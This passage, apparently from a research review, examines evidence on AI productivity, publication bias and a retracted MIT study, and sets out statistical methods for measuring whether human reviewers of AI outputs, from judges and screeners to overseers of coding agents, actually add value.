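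The harder problem is that the features of the studies vary together. Laboratory studies tend to use short tasks with no existing code to learn, and in this set they all measured time. The open-source studies mostly counted commits on established projects. If every short task is in a laboratory and every long one is in a company, no statistical method can separate the effects of setting and length. Tool and skill are equally hard to separate when students test one assistant and professionals test another. Maier and colleagues tested the features one at a time, which can attribute to setting an effect that another feature caused. Testing them all together would require far more than 16 effects.

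Maier and colleagues planned to compare types of coding task but could not find categories that fitted the studies. They therefore left task type out of the analysis, although it may be one of the main reasons results differ.

Randomization was not a significant moderator (p = 0.20), but this doesn't show that non-randomized studies are as reliable as randomized ones. Only five of the 16 effects came from non-randomized studies, none of them in a laboratory, so the comparison mixes the effect of randomizing with the effect of the setting.

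How researchers measured the result can matter more than any of these features. Maier and colleagues also pooled ten studies of people learning to program, and found no clear effect of AI on exam scores (g = 0.14). The effect was 0.76 when students could use AI in the exam and −0.06 when they could not. Whether the exam allowed AI explained about 45% of the heterogeneity, more than setting did for productivity. An exam with AI tests how well students perform with its help, while an exam without it tests what they have learned.

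To separate the effects of features that occur together, researchers have to vary one and hold the others fixed. Cabrera and colleagues did this with the type of task, but few other experiments on human-AI teams have.

### Publication bias

Publication bias arises when studies with impressive results are more likely to be published. It affects small studies most, because a small study usually needs a large effect to be statistically significant. If small studies report larger gains than large ones, some small studies with disappointing results may have gone unpublished.

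Maier and colleagues found a strong pattern of this kind (p < 0.001), but when they used the trim-and-fill method to estimate how many studies were missing, they found none. They suggest that the pattern could reflect real differences between studies, which is plausible because laboratory studies tend to be small and to give people easier tasks. The calculated uncertainty of g also grows with g itself, which makes studies with large effects look less precise. But trim-and-fill can miss publication bias, particularly when true effects vary this much, so its result is weak evidence against it.

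In their 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found signs of publication bias in comparisons with people alone, but none in comparisons with the better partner. They did not correct for the bias because the available methods can overcorrect, so the average gain of 0.64 over people alone may be too high. The negative result on synergy, which comes from comparisons with the better partner, is less vulnerable to this bias, since researchers and journal editors would presumably prefer to report that people and AI work well together.

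Researchers' choice of what to study could bias both results, and no test for missing papers would detect that bias. Berger and colleagues found that all 370 effects came from laboratory or online experiments, with none from people's real work.

### A study that MIT disowned

Statistical checks also can't show whether the data are real. In November 2024, MIT doctoral student Aidan Toner-Rodgers posted a paper about an AI tool at a US company with more than 1,000 researchers. According to The Decoder, the paper reported that teams with AI discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* records that the European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service cited it.

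In May 2025, after a confidential review, MIT said in *Assuring an accurate research record* that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It asked for the paper's withdrawal. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two MIT economists thanked in the paper, said nobody should rely on its findings.

A meta-analysis gives some protection against a case like this. If a false result with a g of 1.5 were added to the 16 coding effects with about equal weight, the average would rise only from 0.33 to 0.40. That protection is missing when one large study is the main evidence about a kind of work, which can easily happen with research inside companies, where outsiders rarely see the data. The results in this case also didn't look obviously wrong. The reported gains shrank from discoveries to products, much as Demirer and colleagues later found that gains shrank from lines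 of code to releases.

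## Measuring whether a human overseer adds value

The value of human oversight is the result of the AI with a human reviewer minus the result of the AI alone. Most individual trials don't measure this, because they compare people who have AI with people who don't. A hospital that wants to know whether doctors should check its AI's diagnoses will learn little from these trials or from a pooled average.

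Suppose doctors at two hospitals are right 75% of the time unaided and 85% of the time with AI. A trial at either hospital would show a gain of 10 percentage points. But if the AI alone is right 80% of the time at the first hospital and 90% at the second, the doctors add 5 points at the first and subtract 5 at the second. The first trial by Goh and colleagues resembled the second hospital, because doctors using GPT-4 scored well below GPT-4 alone. A reviewer can also improve on the AI's answers even when the AI doesn't improve the reviewer's, as probably happened with BCG's consultants on the brand problem.

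### Scoring the same outputs before and after review

The most direct test is to save each AI output before and after human review and have experts score both versions without knowing which is which. This compares two versions of the same case, so it doesn't matter that some cases are harder than others. The test is also safe, because nobody acts on the unreviewed output.

Measuring whether a reviewer adds value requires a right answer that doesn't come from the reviewer. A firm that counts every change its reviewers make as an error caught will always conclude that review helps. If the right answer is unknown, independent experts can judge the outputs. They only need to judge the ones the reviewer changed, because an unchanged output scores the same before and after review, whether or not it was right.

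The method fails when there is no finished AI output to save, for example because the person shaped the answer through a long conversation. It also can't show what would have happened to a patient under the AI's original plan, since the patient receives only the final plan. Reviewers who know researchers are watching may also check more carefully than usual.

If reviewers give their own answer before they see the AI's, researchers can score the person, the AI and the team on every case. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) draws on seven clinical studies that worked this way, including one in which 21 endoscopists judged 504 video clips of growths in the bowel. But people who have already committed to an answer may treat the AI's answer differently, so results from these studies may not apply to reviewers who see the AI's answer first.

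### Why a small effect takes thousands of cases to detect

Suppose an AI is right 99% of the time, and its reviewer has a correction rate of 30% and a keep rate of 99.5%. By the reliance formula, the value of oversight is

$$0.01 \times 0.30 - 0.99 \times 0.005 = 0.00300 - 0.00495 = -0.00195$$

In 100,000 cases, the reviewer corrects 300 wrong answers but makes 495 right ones wrong, so review lowers accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points. If the reviewer made that mistake on one in 1,000 right answers instead of five, review would raise accuracy by 0.2 points.

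Let *f* be the share of all cases that the reviewer fixes and *s* the share that the reviewer spoils. To have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real, a before-and-after study needs about

$$n \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{f + s}{(f - s)^2} = 7.84 \times \frac{0.00795}{0.00195^2} \approx 16{,}000$$

paired cases. A study of that size would contain about 130 changed answers, roughly 80 of them spoiled and 50 fixed, which is just lopsided enough to rule out chance. A study of 1,000 cases would contain about five spoiled answers and three fixed ones, which would show nothing.

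These 16,000 cases are a minimum. The formula treats every case as independent, but cases handled by the same reviewer tend to have similar outcomes, so a study with only a few reviewers needs more cases. If the experts who judge the changed answers get one in ten wrong, the apparent difference shrinks by a fifth and the study needs about 26,000 cases.

### Randomized review

An organisation can also send a random selection of AI outputs to a reviewer and let the others take effect unreviewed. This is the best way to measure how review affects final outcomes, such as patients' health, customers' complaints or delays. It can work even if nobody can tell which answers were right, provided the outcomes show up later.

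Randomized review takes many more cases because the two groups contain different cases, and chance differences between them add noise. Detecting the same 0.2-point loss would take about 90,000 cases, split evenly between the groups.

The bigger obstacle is that leaving outputs unreviewed may be dangerous or illegal. In those cases, researchers can vary the amount of review instead of removing it. The Swedish mammography trial did something similar when it replaced most second readings with AI. Such a trial can measure what a second reviewer adds, but not what the first one does. Researchers could also limit the experiment to cases where mistakes are minor and reversible, but reviewers may behave differently when more is at stake.

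### Planted errors at realistic rates

Researchers who plant errors know the right answers because they made the mistakes themselves. If they plant errors in real work, they need a way to withdraw any planted error the reviewer misses before it does harm.

Measuring how often reviewers correct planted errors is slow when the errors are as rare as they are in real work. Estimating a correction rate of 30% to within 10 percentage points takes about 80 errors, so if one output in 100 is wrong, reviewers have to check about 8,000 outputs. An organisation could spread the planted errors over months of ordinary work, which would also make reviewers less likely to suspect a test.

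Planted errors also don't help measure the keep rate. In the example, even a researcher who knew the correction rate exactly would need about 10,000 correct outputs to establish that review lowers accuracy. Planting errors is most useful for studying rare, serious errors that an ordinary sample would hardly contain.

### When review pays although it lowers accuracy

The reviewer in the example fixes three errors for every five that they introduce. If the average error they fix does more than 1.65 times as much harm as the average error they introduce, review still reduces total harm.

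Suppose 50 of the AI's 1,000 errors in 100,000 cases are severe, and each does 100 times as much harm as a minor one. If a minor error does one unit of harm, the AI alone does 5,950 units. The table shows three reviewers who each fix 300 errors and introduce 495, which lowers accuracy by 0.2 points.

| Severe errors fixed | Severe errors introduced | Total harm after review | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
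| 30 | 0 | 3,175 | −47% |
| 15 | 0 | 4,660 | −22% |
| 15 | 25 | 7,135 | +20% |

The first reviewer is especially good at spotting severe errors and makes only minor ones. If a minor error costs $100, this reviewer prevents about $2.78 of harm per case. At $30 an hour, the review is worth paying for if it takes less than about five and a half minutes. The third reviewer is no better at spotting severe errors than minor ones and introduces severe errors at the same rate as the AI makes them, so review does harm by either measure.

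A before-and-after study of 16,000 cases would include only about eight severe errors, too few to tell these reviewers apart. Researchers could plant severe errors to measure how many a reviewer catches, but they would still have to look for severe errors the reviewer introduces. They should also choose the weights before seeing the results, since different weights can reverse the conclusion.

### Judges, managers and child-welfare screeners

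When people overrule an algorithm in real work, researchers can ask whether the overrides were better than the recommendations they replaced, but often they can see only one side of the comparison. If a judge releases a defendant whom the algorithm would have detained, the records show whether the defendant misbehaved, but if the judge detains someone the algorithm would have released, nobody can see what that person would have done.

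Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed methods to get around this problem for bail decisions in a US city and found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. The algorithm is a risk score from well before today's language models, since the records start in October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. A court could gain by letting only the best judges override the score, if it could identify them in advance.

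Managers who overrule hiring tests also tend to make worse hires. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a test for low-skilled service jobs. An earlier version of the paper reports that the firms introduced the test at different times across 131 locations, and that people hired with it stayed about 15% longer. Among managers with similar applicants, those who overruled the test more often ended up with worse hires. This comparison is between managers, so it doesn't show that every override was a mistake, but it does suggest that the firms would have done better to allow fewer overrides.

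A computer fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, produced more encouraging evidence. Call workers there decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. From August 2016, a statistical model gave them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records. The county later discovered that some inputs had been wrong, so workers had sometimes seen the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) treated the fault as an accidental planted-error study, using data on 11,802 reports from before and after the tool arrived.

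Workers often noticed when a score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation when the correct score was higher, compared with around 30% of the rest. Investigators later opened a case for more than half of the underestimated families they visited, but only 15% of the others in that range, which suggests that the workers were right to worry.

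Workers were worse at resisting scores that were too high. The highest scores came with a "mandatory" label, which workers could override only with a supervisor's approval. Workers sent 66% of all reports with this label for investigation, and 57% of those that had received it by mistake.

Workers could hear the call and look up the correct records, and they had done the job before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think all of this helped, and they wonder whether newer staff would do as well. Many of the wrong scores were close to the correct ones. The study also can't show whether workers would beat a properly working model. It measures something close to a correction rate, whereas the studies of judges and managers include overrides of good recommendations as well as bad ones. The results are compatible if people improve on an algorithm mainly when they have information it lacks.

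De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that showing workers false scores in a randomized trial would have been unethical. Researchers may therefore have to rely on accidents like this one for evidence about the most serious decisions, so it is important that organisations record and disclose faults.

### Combining independent judgments

A person who knows something the AI doesn't can also contribute without reviewing its answer. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) combined 40,762 existing physician diagnoses of 2,133 written cases with the answers of five language models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The physicians never saw the models' answers.

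Each physician or model could rank several diagnoses. The first earned 1 point, the second 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on. The researchers gave more weight to more accurate sources. Suppose a physician ranks pneumonia first and a blood clot in the lung second, while an equally weighted model ranks the clot first. The combined ranking puts the clot ahead of the physician's first choice, by 1.5 points to 1.

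Groups that combined physicians and models did better than individual physicians, individual models, and groups of only physicians or only models. Adding a single physician improved every model, even though most of the models were more accurate than the average physician. The models failed to list the right diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases, and an individual physician listed it in 30% to 38% of those. When a physician and a model were both wrong, they tended to give different wrong answers, so their errors seldom reinforced each other.

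The gain was smallest for the best model, so it may be smaller still with current models. The cases also came from an online platform whose editors may have favoured instructive ones. Zöller and colleagues consider their results an upper limit on the likely benefit in a clinic.

Independence matters because a second opinion can correct a mistake only if it doesn't repeat it. If three judges are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time when their errors are unrelated, but only 80% when they always make the same errors. In practice, errors overlap. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, found that individuals without AI were right 67.8% of the time, while simulated committees of these individuals were right 70.5% of the time. The committees would have reached 75.6% if their members' errors had been independent.

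Seeing AI advice doesn't always increase the overlap in errors. In the same experiment, people who had AI help during the task shared fewer errors than people who never had it. But a reviewer who accepts the AI's answer without checking it adds no second opinion.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple rule in which a person and an AI answer independently. If they agree, that answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides, also without seeing the AI's answer. Using more than 41,000 human judgments from ten datasets, the researchers calculated that this rule would be 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice. Part of the gain comes from the second person, who decided between 22% and 49% of cases.

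People with AI advice were too attached to their first answer. When the AI was right and they had been wrong, they switched only 34% of the time, while the second person in the new arrangement sided with the AI 71% of the time. But when the AI was wrong and the first person was right, people who received advice kept their own answer 80% of the time, while the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. The new arrangement raised average accuracy but caught fewer of the AI's errors. Based on the averages Berger and colleagues report, giving one person advice would do less total harm if mistakes on cases the AI gets wrong were more than about three times as harmful as other mistakes.

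Combining judgments also stops helping once the AI is good enough. If two people are each right with probability *h*, the AI is right with probability *a*, and all errors are independent, the rule beats the AI alone only if

$$\frac{a}{1-a} < \left(\frac{h}{1-h}\right)^2$$

Two people who are each right 80% of the time would improve an AI that is right less than about 94% of the time. To improve an AI that is right 99% of the time, each person would have to be right about 91% of the time, and more often if errors overlap.

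### Reviewing the work of AI agents

An agent may take dozens of steps before anyone looks at the result, so its reviewer has more to check than a single diagnosis or score. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent produced correct code, code that passed the automatic checks despite a hidden defect, or code that visibly failed them. Participants readily noticed the visible failures, but they often missed the hidden defects and still felt highly confident. Some made only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it.

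The visible failures are little help in measuring the value of oversight, because the automatic checks had already caught them. A human reviewer adds most by finding what those checks miss, and people in this experiment were bad at that. However, the participants hadn't written the code and had no users to answer to, so professional programmers working on their own projects might look harder.

Better displays may not be enough to make overseers more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer. A new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Measuring only speed or confidence would have made the interface look successful.

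Another approach is to give the reviewer an AI assistant. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes an experiment in which machine-learning researchers have an hour to find planted errors in a paper written by an agent. One group can question "audit agents" about the work, while the other has the paper and the code but no AI tools. This tests whether AI helps the overseer. Measuring what the person adds would also require scoring the audit agents alone on the same paper. *DiscoveryAgent* does test an auditor alone, but on a separate benchmark with a different scoring method.

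*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing finished outputs can't reliably catch agents' errors, and that people need to supervise agents during the task. Such supervision may be necessary, but its value is harder to measure. If someone stops an agent halfway through a task, researchers can't compare the supervised result with what the agent would have produced alone. They could copy the agent's state just before the intervention and let the copy continue in an isolated test environment. This would work for software, but not when the agent's next step depends on how a real customer replies.

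### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Many laws assume that a human overseer makes an algorithm safer. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policy documents, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws. Canada, for example, requires a human to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk AI. According to Green, most research suggests that people can't reliably do what these rules require. Green argues that the rules therefore make it acceptable to use faulty algorithms, and let agencies and vendors blame front-line staff when something goes wrong.

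Green doesn't propose to let algorithms decide alone. Before adopting one, an agency would have to justify in writing that it suits the decision and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review the justification, and the agency would need approval to use the algorithm. The results for judges and managers support Green's doubts, although neither study was designed to test a legal safeguard. An agency could gather the required evidence by having staff review the algorithm's outputs before any take effect, but as the sample-size example shows, it might need thousands of cases with known answers.

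One argument for keeping a human overseer is that somebody has to be accountable, and a court can hold a person responsible but not an algorithm. This is a reason to name a responsible person even if that person doesn't improve accuracy. But accountability may not make people oversee the algorithm better. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, while misconduct by defendants hardly changed. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that recommendations of leniency made judges 30–40% more likely to be lenient in borderline cases, perhaps because judges expected less blame if the decision went wrong.

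Human review can also be worthwhile despite lowering average accuracy if it catches rare, severe errors. The child-welfare screeners sometimes caught serious errors, but reviewers often missed the hidden defects in agents' code. The strength of this argument for oversight therefore depends on the evidence that a particular group of reviewers catches the severe errors in question.

The third reply concerns contestability, the ability of people affected by a decision to challenge it. Green acknowledges that automated decisions can threaten due process and that judging individual circumstances requires a human. But that human doesn't have to check every decision. Someone who hears appeals sees a higher share of errors and can learn facts that weren't in the algorithm's data. Suppose one in five appealed decisions is wrong, and the reviewer from the earlier example hears the appeals. If the reviewer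 corrects wrong decisions and keeps right ones at the same rates as before, review raises accuracy on those cases by 5.6 percentage points instead of lowering it by 0.2. Appeals don't help people who don't know they can appeal, so they can't replace checks on the whole system.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems the Act classes as high-risk. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop the system. The requirements also explicitly include being able to stay aware of automation bias.

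When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. There are exceptions for some police, border and asylum uses. If each person independently rejected 30% of false matches, together they would stop 51%. The second check would add little if both simply trusted the system.

Article 14 calls for effective oversight, but it does not require developers to measure whether reviewed output is better than unreviewed output. Warning people about automation bias is also a weak safeguard, since the physicians trained to evaluate AI critically still followed wrong advice from GPT-4o.

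The requirement doesn't apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The delay was partly because technical standards weren't ready, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. By then only one harmonised standard, on quality management, had appeared.
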